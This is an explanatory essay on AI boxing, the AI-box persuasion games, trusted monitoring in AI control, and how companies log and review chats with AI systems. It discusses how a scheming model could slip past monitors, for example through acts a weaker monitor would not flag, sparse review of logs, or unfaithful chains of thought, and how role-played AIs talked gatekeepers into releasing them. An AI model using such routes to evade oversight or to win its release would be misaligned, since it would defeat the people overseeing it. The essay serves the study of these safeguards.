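# Private Conversation, Logged Transcripts and Trusted Monitoring in AI Control

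## What is an AI box, and what do logs and monitors add to it?

An AI box confines an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, usually text. Suppose developers build a system more capable than they are and cannot yet tell whether it is safe. They could run it on a sealed computer with no network connection, type questions to it and read its answers on a screen. The person who talks to the AI and has the power to release it is called the gatekeeper. A box with no channel would be safer, but nobody could get any work out of the system or learn much about it.

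The best-known objection to boxing is that the AI could take control of the person it talks to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) presented this objection as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to an internet mailing list. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers, who would keep the AI inside until they were convinced that it was safe. The other speaker grants that this might hold a machine duller than a human, but argues that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks both faster and better than any person, could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Securing the hardware further would not solve this, because the human is the weak point. The first speaker is not persuaded and replies that he can always say no, whatever the AI writes.

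Yudkowsky played the AI in two games meant to settle the question, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Both gatekeepers let him out. When a member of the list remarked on this, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, did not dispute it and declined to show the conversations. Two unpublished games between humans are weak evidence about machines, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal".

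The games also defined release narrowly. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, the AI won only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it go. A gatekeeper who gave it an internet connection that could only request pages had not released it, even if a real AI could obviously have used that connection to escape. This distinction is hard to maintain outside a game. It is more useful to apply "release" to any decision that gives an AI more access to the world, such as opening the box completely, connecting it to the internet or giving it a password, and to specify which decision is meant.

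### From one reader to several

In the 2002 picture, only the AI and the gatekeeper ever see their conversation. Keeping a log lets other people read it later. A log is a stored record of a conversation or of a system's actions, such as a laptop's browsing history, and the log of one conversation is its transcript. A colleague who was asleep during the conversation can read the transcript the next morning to see what the AI wrote and what the gatekeeper answered.

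The system at the other end of the channel has also changed. The AI in the box could only talk, whereas an agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code, over many steps. An agent asked for a cheap train ticket opens the booking site, compares fares and fills in the form. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, the important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. An agent's log therefore holds commands, files and web requests, often with very little conversation.

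It may also hold the model's reasoning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved their models by letting them use more computing power on intermediate steps before a final answer. When those steps are written out as reasoning, the text is called a chain of thought. Anyone checking the model would like to read it, since it may show why the model did something as well as what it did.

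A model's chain of thought does not always show how it reached its answer. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments in which models gave a logical argument for an answer they had actually taken from a hint they should have ignored, such as the correct choice in a multiple-choice test always being "B". They also warn that training a model against a monitor's output risks making the monitor less reliable. A chain of thought is good evidence when it contains something alarming, but much weaker evidence when it looks innocent.

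A monitor is a program or model that reads another model's output and flags what looks wrong. A spam filter does this job for email. According to Casper and Mindermann, nearly all of the most advanced AI systems have monitoring tools, though developers apply them with varying rigour, and different tools examine the user's inputs, the model's outputs, its chain of thought or its internal workings.

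### How trusted monitoring works

A spam filter is too simple to collude with spammers, but a monitor that is itself a capable AI model might not be loyal. This problem is part of AI control, which is research on staying safe even if a model is trying to defeat its safeguards. Banks take a similar precaution when they require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting any particular clerk.

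Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, interviewed two Redwood Research researchers who helped develop AI control. Shlegeris gave two reasons why a developer might be safe from deliberate harm by a model. The model might not attempt harm, or it might try as hard as it can and fail. Work on the model's intentions is usually called alignment, while control research aims to make the attempt fail. In an October talk, *AI Control*, Shlegeris (2024) described control as reducing catastrophic risk "by assuming misalignment", that is, by planning as if the model's goals were opposed to ours. This is a planning assumption and implies nothing about whether any current model is plotting.

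Control researchers divide models into trusted and untrusted. A trusted model is one that its developers judge too weak to be secretly working against them. An untrusted model is more capable, and its developers cannot rule out that possibility. Researchers can use a trusted model to check an untrusted model's work. The terms are a little misleading, because developers trust a model on the basis of its limited abilities and may class another as untrusted without having caught it doing anything wrong.

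The judgement can also rest on fairly weak evidence. In April 2024, Shlegeris classed GPT-4 as trusted, mainly because it gave poor answers when asked how it would seize power. He told Filan that he wished he had a better argument.

If the capable model is scheming, having a second copy check its work would probably add very little protection. Shlegeris told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI models' loyalties are strongly correlated, so probably either all of them are scheming or none are. He contrasted this with companies that have a second employee review sensitive actions. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, he said, so the reviewer is probably not one.

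Trusted monitoring gives the checking to the weaker model instead. It has three steps:

1. The untrusted model acts. It might write some code to run, or a message to send.
2. A trusted model reads the act and rates how suspicious it looks.
3. People examine the highest-rated cases and decide what to do about them.

The rating step exists because human attention is scarce. Greenblatt suggested to Filan that people might look at something like 0.1% of actions, as opposed to 10% or 0.0001%. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, 0.1% is a thousand cases, which a team of reviewers could get through. Reviewing 10% would mean a hundred thousand cases, and 0.0001% would mean one.

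With these numbers, the trusted model only needs to rank a harmful act among the thousand most suspicious of the day, which people then review. It does not need to work out what the more capable model is trying to do. The scheme fails if the act looks ordinary to the weaker model, because then no person ever sees it, or if a person sees the act and cannot recognise the harm. Greenblatt accepted this limit. He and Shlegeris had in mind AIs of roughly human ability, and he thought control was very unlikely to work, at least with the technology of the time, on systems so much more capable than people that even long and careful review would miss what they were doing.

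### Before the act or after it

The review in steps two and three can happen before or after an action takes effect. Review beforehand is possible because a language model cannot act on a file or a website by itself. It produces text, and another program carries out what the text describes. Shlegeris described a typical arrangement to Filan in which one set of machines runs the model, another runs the code that the model writes, and a third passes messages between them. The developer can therefore have a trusted model read each proposed action before it is carried out.

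He imagined a researcher with several AI assistants open in different tabs. Occasionally, a red exclamation mark appears on one of them because the trusted model has flagged a command. That assistant stops work until the researcher has read and approved the command. If the command looks bad, it never runs, and people can then pause or shut down other AIs while they investigate.

Review after the act means reading the log. It takes fewer resources and delays no one, since the agents keep working while the reviewers read. Greenblatt pointed out that if people keep reviewing 1% of an AI's actions, the AI can only rarely be doing things that a person would recognise as wrong. To see why, suppose that the 1% is a random sample and that reviewers recognise every bad act they read. A single bad act has a 99% chance of going unread. If the agent does it a hundred times, the chance that every instance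 goes unread is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after three hundred times it is about 5%.

Reviewing logs after the fact works fairly well against repeated misbehaviour but poorly against a single irreversible act. Reviewers will catch an agent that writes slightly faulty code every day. But an agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger needs to do so only once, and a reviewer who finds the log entry a week later can only limit the damage. Acts of that kind have to be reviewed before they happen, which means accepting a delay.

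### Record, reader and power to stop

Calling an AI system "monitored" can mean that its activity is recorded, that someone or something reads the record, or that the reader can stop what is happening. A shop camera shows how these differ. It may record to a disk that no one has opened in years, or a guard in another city may watch the screen but only be able to telephone the police.

Even specialists blur the distinction between logs and monitors. Casper and Mindermann list event-loggers as a type of monitor, alongside filters and anomaly detectors, although a program that only logs events doesn't read anything in the sense that matters here. Elsewhere in their report they are more careful, listing auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility separately among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

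The answers come apart in practice.

| Arrangement | Does a record exist? | Does anyone or anything read it? | Can the reader stop what is happening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored chat that no one opens | Yes | No | No |
| A program that scans yesterday's chats for abuse | Yes | Yes, a day late | No, though the company can close the account |
| A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, for that reply |
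| An agent whose flagged commands wait for approval | Usually | Yes | Yes, for the commands it flags |

A log that people can read is easy to mistake for one that they do read. Shlegeris told Filan that Google engineers who work on Gmail never log in directly to the machines that run it. Their commands pass through an intermediate server, which logs them, and other people can look at the logs. Logging may well deter a dishonest engineer, who cannot know whether anyone will look, but it catches him only if someone does. Greenblatt warned in the same interview that, without good countermeasures, a company might let its staff talk to a powerful AI about anything and have no one follow up even when the AI behaved suspiciously.

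The power to stop an AI also varies. A filter can block one reply and leave the conversation running. A reviewer may be able to reject a command but lack the authority to shut down the agent that proposed it, and the agent may take several hundred more steps before someone with that authority reads the reviewer's message.

By these measures, the old AI box was very well guarded in one respect, because the gatekeeper read every word as it arrived and nothing could happen without his consent. But nobody else read the conversation or had the power to release the AI, so the AI had to persuade only him.

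## Why was the AI-box conversation kept private?

In March 2002 Yudkowsky promised Nathan Russell $10 if Russell kept him in the box, and in July he promised David McFadzean $20. According to Yudkowsky, the only rules he and his opponents agreed on in advance were to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. When he announced both games to the mailing list on 6 July, he had just used his experience of them to write a much fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to run the test again.

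Yudkowsky says that in both games he voluntarily kept to the protocol's rules for the AI's side, such as offering no real money or favours, but that he wishes he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper's side in time. The protocol therefore describes how he came to think people should run the contest, and only partly what Russell and McFadzean did.

The protocol makes the conversation private in two ways. Within the story, the gatekeeper has nobody to consult or overrule him, which I'll call isolation. After the game, nobody but the players reads what they wrote, which I'll call secrecy. A test could have either without the other. For example, a lone gatekeeper could publish his transcript.

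### A gatekeeper with nobody to ask

Yudkowsky isolated the gatekeeper because he wanted to test the claim that a gatekeeper can always say no. That claim is about one person's resolve, and a committee would test something else. The protocol therefore gives a single gatekeeper sole power to let the AI completely out of the box. The person playing the gatekeeper may not talk to friends during the game. He may invent advice from imaginary friends and make the AI answer it, but he may not make the AI argue before an imaginary committee.

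Keeping the conversation private denies the gatekeeper a second opinion. Imagining what a friend would advise is a poor substitute, because that advice comes from the same mind the AI has been trying to influence for the past hour.

Yudkowsky also specified that the gatekeeper has both the right and the physical ability to release the AI. He noted that where security is lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that this was not what the experiment was testing. The rule prevents the AI's side from winning so easily. It also removes a common protection in organisations, where the person at the keyboard often needs permission from someone more senior.

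A careful gatekeeper might want a week to think. Under the protocol, the AI player can simply announce that the week has passed and resume the conversation. Without this rule, a gatekeeper could escape the argument by asking for things that two people typing to each other cannot act out. But the person playing the gatekeeper then gets only a few seconds, instead of a week, to notice a flaw in the argument.

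The AI player also decides what any test of the AI shows. This rule stops the gatekeeper from ending the argument by inventing a convenient fact. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper cannot reply that the cure killed all the patients. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what he finds. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI could rewrite its own code and manipulate how its thoughts appeared. A real laboratory, however, would want to run such tests itself, on equipment the AI did not control.

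Finally, the gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time. Until then, he cannot arrange to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom. The experiment needs this rule, but real operators can stop reading or switch a machine off whenever they like.

Still, Yudkowsky gave the gatekeeper strong defences. The gatekeeper may be illogical, drop out of character or say that he does not care what the tests show, and he has the final say in disputes about the rules. Yudkowsky wrote that he was trying to resolve a disputed question, not to design a fair game, and that if the AI side had no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer.

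The result is harder to apply to a whole institution. In another message that July, Yudkowsky wrote that proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, stop mattering once someone has clearly shown that people will fail to hold the AI inside. But his games could show this for at most one person at a time, talking to the AI alone, while a sealed laboratory has other people in it.

### Why the players kept the transcript secret

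The protocol forbids both players from ever revealing anything about the game except its outcome, unless both consent. Yudkowsky included instructions for making the chat channel secret and invitation-only. But he wanted the game's existence to be public, and suggested that the players announce the match and the stake on a public forum beforehand. He also suggested that a gatekeeper who released the AI send a message saying so, digitally signed if possible.

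Yudkowsky declined to show the conversations, explaining that keeping them secret was "part of the point". He did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that it would not have convinced them. If they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recalled making secrecy a condition when he first proposed the game, to avoid dealing with people who said they would have done it differently.

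This argument for privacy is stronger than it may sound, because persuasion is usually fitted to the person being persuaded. Love letters and swindlers' letters that worked on their recipients tend to seem weak to other readers. A reader who is unmoved by a transcript has learned that he can resist an argument made for somebody else, but a good persuader would have tried something different on him.

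Yudkowsky's protocol also gives a second reason for privacy, that neither player need worry about embarrassment. This reason came up again in the discussion of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024), which describes releasing a human opponent called Ra. One of the two players defended keeping the conversation secret because it contained many things they would not want to see posted, and thought it would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. Another participant suggested that the AI player would have held back, and that the gatekeeper would have had a large incentive to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the sucker who let the AI out. In 2013, a commenter on an earlier game had asked whether anyone thought they could win as the AI if the logs were going to be published.

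If these players are right, secrecy may have helped produce the result as well as shielding it from sceptics. A gatekeeper who expects his colleagues to read the transcript has a reason to say no regardless of what the AI writes. None of these games tests the idea properly, which would take many pairs of players, some expecting publication and some not.

### What a missing transcript hides

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from ruling out motives unrelated to the game. A gatekeeper might have taken a bribe. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) reports a suspicion among sceptics that Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had agreed to lose because a win for the AI would draw attention to the risks of AI. Even with two honest players, the result could be misleading if the AI player won by exploiting a feature of the game that a real boxed AI could not. With a transcript, readers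 could at least look for signs of this.

Yudkowsky answered a version of this objection at the time. Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, had asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, starting with his agreement to the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper judges whether anyone has broken the rules and has to announce his own defeat. The AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and if he can get that consent, it "shows something in itself". This reasonably answers the worry that one player might cheat the other, but it doesn't help if both players would prefer to report a win for the AI.

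Hal Finney, another member of the list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers really were, a doubt that applies even if everyone was honest. They had said that they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper publicly before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in. Anyone could then read that conversation to see how convinced the gatekeeper had been, and judge how impressive it was if he later gave in.

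Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, and added it to his page. The proposal would have kept the game secret while giving readers something to check. It would not have ruled out bribery, and it would probably have made the AI's task harder, because a gatekeeper who has argued his case in public has his pride at stake.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky corrected Finney on a detail. The game with McFadzean had lasted about four hours, although McFadzean had to listen for only two. He could have stopped halfway and collected his $20.

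pinkgothic's game allows a rough test of Yudkowsky's fear that a published transcript would be useless. Playing as the AI, pinkgothic won against a gatekeeper who had put the chance of losing at 0%. With the gatekeeper's consent, pinkgothic then published the logs, including a lost section that the two players reconstructed from memory.

The top-rated comment started much as Yudkowsky would have predicted, with the commenter saying that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here". But the same commenter found the log very convincing as a sign that somebody would let a real boxed AI out. Another reader had thought it unlikely that a sane person of average intelligence would release an AI, but now thought it very likely. A third still did not believe the result, but accepted that it seemed real, "unlike with nonpublic iterations".

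The reaction that Yudkowsky expected did occur, but publication seems to have persuaded people anyway. The sample is small and unrepresentative, since it consists of a few users of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a favourite subject. But their comments suggest that a reader can be sure he would have refused and still conclude that someone else would not, which is enough to worry about if the box has only one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky may not have held strongly to secrecy by then. pinkgothic had assumed that he would oppose publication, but wrote to him and found that this was a misreading.

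An outsider can also check a game without the log being published. In 2013, Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported a win as the AI, and a third person wrote that he had read the logs and that the players had followed the rules. A participant in the 2024 discussion proposed a more formal version, in which a trusted reader would report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe or whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out to publicise AI safety. This would answer much of the objection about motives and spare the players embarrassment, but readers would have to trust the checker.

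### Later games

After 2002, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could convince them to release him. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that they seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but that the money tempted him. He made sure they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

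Yudkowsky won both of the cheap games and one of the three expensive ones. Perhaps gatekeepers hold out better when giving in costs them real money. The gatekeeper who lost an expensive game later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes and mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, which fits this explanation. But there were only five games, and if the three wins and two losses fell at random among them, both cheap games would be wins 30% of the time.

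The two defeats are some evidence against collusion. If Yudkowsky had arranged his earlier wins with the other players, he would have had little reason to think he could beat strangers who stood to lose thousands of dollars.

Tuxedage won two games in 2013, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. The win as the AI was against a player called SoundLogic, under rules Tuxedage had changed. Yudkowsky's rules allowed a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without considering it, or to browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage banned both as contrary to the spirit of the experiment. The change makes the game more engaging, but it also stops gatekeepers from paying very little attention, which is a good way to resist persuasion.

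Someone later asked SoundLogic whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic said no, describing it as more than a momentary lapse and comparing it to a phase that had lasted quite a while. This is one player's remark about one game, but it suggests that a real delay before release, which Yudkowsky's protocol replaces with a line of text, might have changed the outcome.

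To find out whether the win had come from skill or luck, Tuxedage then accepted the two challengers who offered the most money, and lost to both. One was Alexei, who had commented on the report of the earlier games that it was not that hard to say no. He offered $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. Their game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei's comment had put his confidence on record before the game, though it was not the public questioning that Finney had wanted.

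The 2024 game had fewer controls. Datawitch and Ra lived together, bet no money on the result and did not register the game publicly in advance, although Datawitch told a few friends. They typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, but the rules required the gatekeeper to keep the AI in for only two hours to win. Datawitch, like McFadzean, therefore lost after the required time had passed. If someone else had ended both conversations on schedule, both gatekeepers would apparently have won, unless their opponents had planned for the shorter time and won sooner.

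Several readers responded by offering to play as gatekeepers for money. One was willing to bet up to $100,000 against $10,000, with a referee both sides accepted, and predicted that nobody would take the bet. A loss by that gatekeeper would be much more impressive than any of the wins described here.

In another game, the gatekeeper won by behaving like a bureaucracy. When the AI player made a suggestion, the gatekeeper replied that the law did not allow anyone to test it, or offered to check with a colleague and return with a clarifying question. The AI player complained that this made everything take three times as long, and lost after two hours and twenty minutes. The colleagues were imaginary, so pretending to consult them provided no independent advice, but it did use up time.

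The gatekeeper made alarming concessions. By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to continuous video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won, because none of this counted as letting the AI out under Yudkowsky's rules, although each of these concessions released the AI in a broader sense.

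### Early proposals for committees and second readers

Yudkowsky did not think that a lone gatekeeper was the only arrangement worth testing. His 2002 page lists variants that others might try:

- A committee of gatekeepers, all or most of whom the AI must convince.
- One gatekeeper who simulates a committee.
- A gatekeeper who is physically able to release the AI but has no right to do so.
- A committee whose members can each release the AI but have the right to do so only together. The AI can talk secretly to any member, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely.
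- A game that the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous gift, with a third-party judge listening to the chat to decide whether this has happened.

He said that he did not have time for any of these and that anyone who wanted to test them was on their own. The version with secret conversations is the most interesting here because one member's private talk with the AI could be a weakness for the whole committee, and the member's report of that talk may be false. A shared log would establish what they said.

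Anders Sandberg, another member of the mailing list, also suggested an audience or a committee. He imagined a role-playing game in which the committee and the public sat in one room while the AI talked to them over a computer link. Yudkowsky said he would be interested in the results but asked Sandberg to report them as role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance of winning. Sandberg thought his gaming group might be too easy to persuade, since at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

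In 2013, a commenter on Tuxedage's report made the clearest early proposal for a second reader. The AI would talk to one gatekeeper, while another read the transcripts and had no other contact with either of them. Neither the AI nor the first gatekeeper would know who this reader was, or perhaps even that there was one. The AI would be released only if all the gatekeepers agreed. The commenter also wanted scheduled breaks, a compulsory delay before any release, and other readers to check the transcripts for lies.

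Under this proposal, unlike in 2002, the gatekeeper does not decide alone, and someone outside the conversation routinely reads it. The hidden reader also has some advantages over another committee member. The AI cannot address someone it does not know about, and the reader can go through the transcript slowly, without pressure to reply. Most importantly, the commenter gave this reader a veto, without which the reader might learn of the AI's release only after it had happened.

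Other forum users were unimpressed. One thought a capable AI could keep up the pressure through any number of scheduled breaks. Another argued that even discussing such precautions would lead people to take less care to prove an AI safe in the first place. Someone else pointed out that a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. The reply was that this only raised a five-inch fence by half an inch, since to a sufficiently superior intelligence a group is just several copies of the same kind of brain. That reply depends entirely on the gap in ability being enormous, and we cannot learn much about such a gap from games between humans.

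### How much can a secret win show?

Published accounts of these games give a biased estimate of how often the AI wins, because players choose what to publish. Most of the public transcripts come from games that the gatekeeper won, with pinkgothic's game the main exception. A gatekeeper who wins has little to hide, since his method was to keep saying no. An AI player who wins may want to use the same approach again, and may have written things that neither player wants made public. Tuxedage said that only "truly absurd amounts of money" would secure the release of the logs.

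Announcements of results are probably biased in the other direction, because a surprising win by the AI player makes a better story. A gatekeeper who talks for two hours and then wins, as expected, may never mention it. One reader of the 2024 account said he had won as the gatekeeper and wondered whether people in his position tended not to report it. Some losing AI players do write up their defeats, as in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

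Announcements and transcripts could give very different impressions of how often the AI wins. Suppose people play 100 games and the AI wins 10. They announce all 10 AI wins but only 30 of the 90 gatekeeper wins, and they publish transcripts of one AI win and 19 gatekeeper wins. Someone who reads only the announcements will think the AI wins 25% of the time. Someone who reads only the transcripts will think it wins 5% of the time, and may also conclude that AI players are not very good, because most of the ones they saw failed. Neither reader can work out that the true rate is 10%.

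Even if the conversation stays private, a single genuine win disproves the claim that nobody could ever talk a determined person into releasing an AI. Yudkowsky set out to refute roughly this claim, and his two later losses do not matter for that purpose. The only evidence for his wins is the players' word, so how much the wins should persuade a sceptic depends on how far the sceptic trusts the players.

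A secret win is much less useful for questions about how to guard an AI. It doesn't show which argument worked, whether the gatekeeper would have held out if he had something real to lose, whether he would have changed his mind after a night's sleep, or whether a second reader would have stopped the release. Yudkowsky claimed less for the games than many of his readers did. He called them anecdotal and added that whether anecdotal evidence is better than none "is between you and your philosophy of science".

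## Who keeps a record of people's conversations with AI systems, and who reads it?

Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers could keep their conversations secret because nobody else had a copy. But when people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company that runs the model receives everything they type and decides how long to store it.

### How long the companies keep a chat

The retention periods below apply to consumer accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

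| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them at any time | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Erased, except for chats that a human reviewer has read |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days | Not used for training | 72 hours |
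| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years |

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete every copy. OpenAI may keep a copy that it has already separated from the user's account. If one of Google's reviewers has read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, whatever the user does afterwards. Giving feedback also extends the record. If a Claude user clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer about her blood test, Anthropic may keep the data associated with that click for five years.

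Permission to train has a similar effect. In 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who let it train models on their chats, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. It stores these chats without the user's identity. Users who later change their minds can keep their chats out of future training, but Anthropic cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

Google also collects what it calls "model thinking steps", so its logs may include some of the model's reasoning as well as both sides of the conversation.

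### Who is allowed to read it

Google routinely has people read some ordinary Gemini chats. These reviewers, including contractors, judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but it warns users not to type anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. Users can opt out of this quality review by turning off a setting or using temporary chats, but people may still review their chats for safety.

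OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a narrower route for safety cases, in which automated systems flag an account or a conversation and trained staff then read it in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. When they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Anthropic's strictest access rules are in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which deals with business customers who use its most capable models. No employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a specific reason, such as an automated flag, and each time the system records who opened it in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

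### Reading millions of conversations

No company could employ enough people to read everything its users write, so programs do most of the reading. The most common kind is a classifier, which scores how well text fits a category, such as threats of violence. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and software that compares files with known illegal images.

Classifiers make mistakes, and when their target is very rare, most of their flags will be wrong. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations in a day, and 100 of these involve someone planning an attack. A classifier catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. The human reviewers then receive about 100,000 harmless conversations along with the 99 dangerous ones. If the company required a higher score before flagging a conversation, reviewers would read far fewer innocent users' conversations,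 but the classifier would miss more of the dangerous ones.

A single message may also contain too little information to reveal a risk. OpenAI says that some risks appear only over a long conversation, or across several. For example, a question about a school's opening hours is usually harmless, but it is alarming if the same person wrote last week about shooting the pupils.

Classifiers detect only what their designers have thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Anthropic built to learn what else people were doing with Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify the user. Software groups similar summaries together, and a model writes a title and a description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, since a description of three people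 might identify one of them, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. An analyst can then see which subjects people discuss, such as fixing web pages or writing cover letters, without opening anyone's chat.

Anthropic has also used Clio for enforcement. Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To do that, someone had to trace the pattern back to particular users, so users stay anonymous only until the company decides to act.

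*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) later used a similar method, with models sorting a large sample of messages by subject so that no researcher needed to read them. The successor most relevant to the AI-box question is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI was distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Signs of severe distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, which suggests that a company relying on complaints would miss many of them.

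That study is unusual in treating the AI's influence on the person as the possible danger. The systems that companies run on public chats are mostly meant to guard against the user, whereas the gatekeeper in 2002 was supposed to guard against the AI.

### Businesses that want nothing stored

Many businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API conversations within 30 days, but some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which it stores nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the equivalent for eligible API customers, whose prompts and answers OpenAI discards after processing each request. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people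 to check because American law requires AI companies to report such images.

Google lets the administrator of a business account choose whether to keep Gemini conversations for a set period, such as three months or three years, or indefinitely. Even with history switched off, new chats stay on the account for up to 72 hours.

A program can check a request as it arrives and delete it immediately, so monitoring is possible without storage. But without storage, today's request can't be compared with last week's. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic decided that this was too great a limitation for its most capable models, the Mythos class, and began to require 30 days of storage even from customers who were used to having nothing stored. It argued that some attacks, and larger campaigns of espionage or extortion, only become visible across many requests. The use of an employee's stolen password may also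 be visible only as a change in the account's behaviour, because each request can look normal on its own.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make such storage difficult. On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative for them called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. The conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, but not the text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who can share the conversation to appeal.

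Outsiders could not yet check whether the system worked as promised. OpenAI had not published the technical details but planned to release them in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to objections from business customers. Under the replacement, which Anthropic described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the logs and send any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

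This suits a bank whose password has been stolen or whose employee is misbehaving, because the bank wants to know and has people trained to investigate. It helps less if the people misusing the model also receive the flags. OpenAI's version, in which OpenAI gets its own signal, seems better designed for that case, although a category and a severity rating may not be enough to justify cutting off a large customer.

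The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so eligible customers got zero retention on the affected models in the meantime. For those months, Anthropic gave up the stored record it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Its customers' objections evidently had a strong influence on this decision.

### Records that courts and laws require

A court can order a company to keep conversations that its retention policy says it will delete. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether people had used ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that some users were angry when they found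 out. One user's social media post asking whether deleted chats were really being saved for a judge drew more than a million views.

The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, since there was nothing to preserve. For everyone else it covered, it lasted until late September 2025, when OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule for new chats, though it still had to keep what it had already preserved. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats as evidence, including personal chats unrelated to journalism, with identifying details removed. A more senior judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

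Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace what went wrong and monitor how the systems are working. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

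Article 12 will not cover most of the public's chats, because using a chatbot does not in itself make an ordinary conversation high-risk. It also requires a log of events, which need not be a full transcript. The Act deals with the reader separately, in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a high-risk system, so the legislators evidently did not think a log would be enough.

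### When a flag did not lead to help

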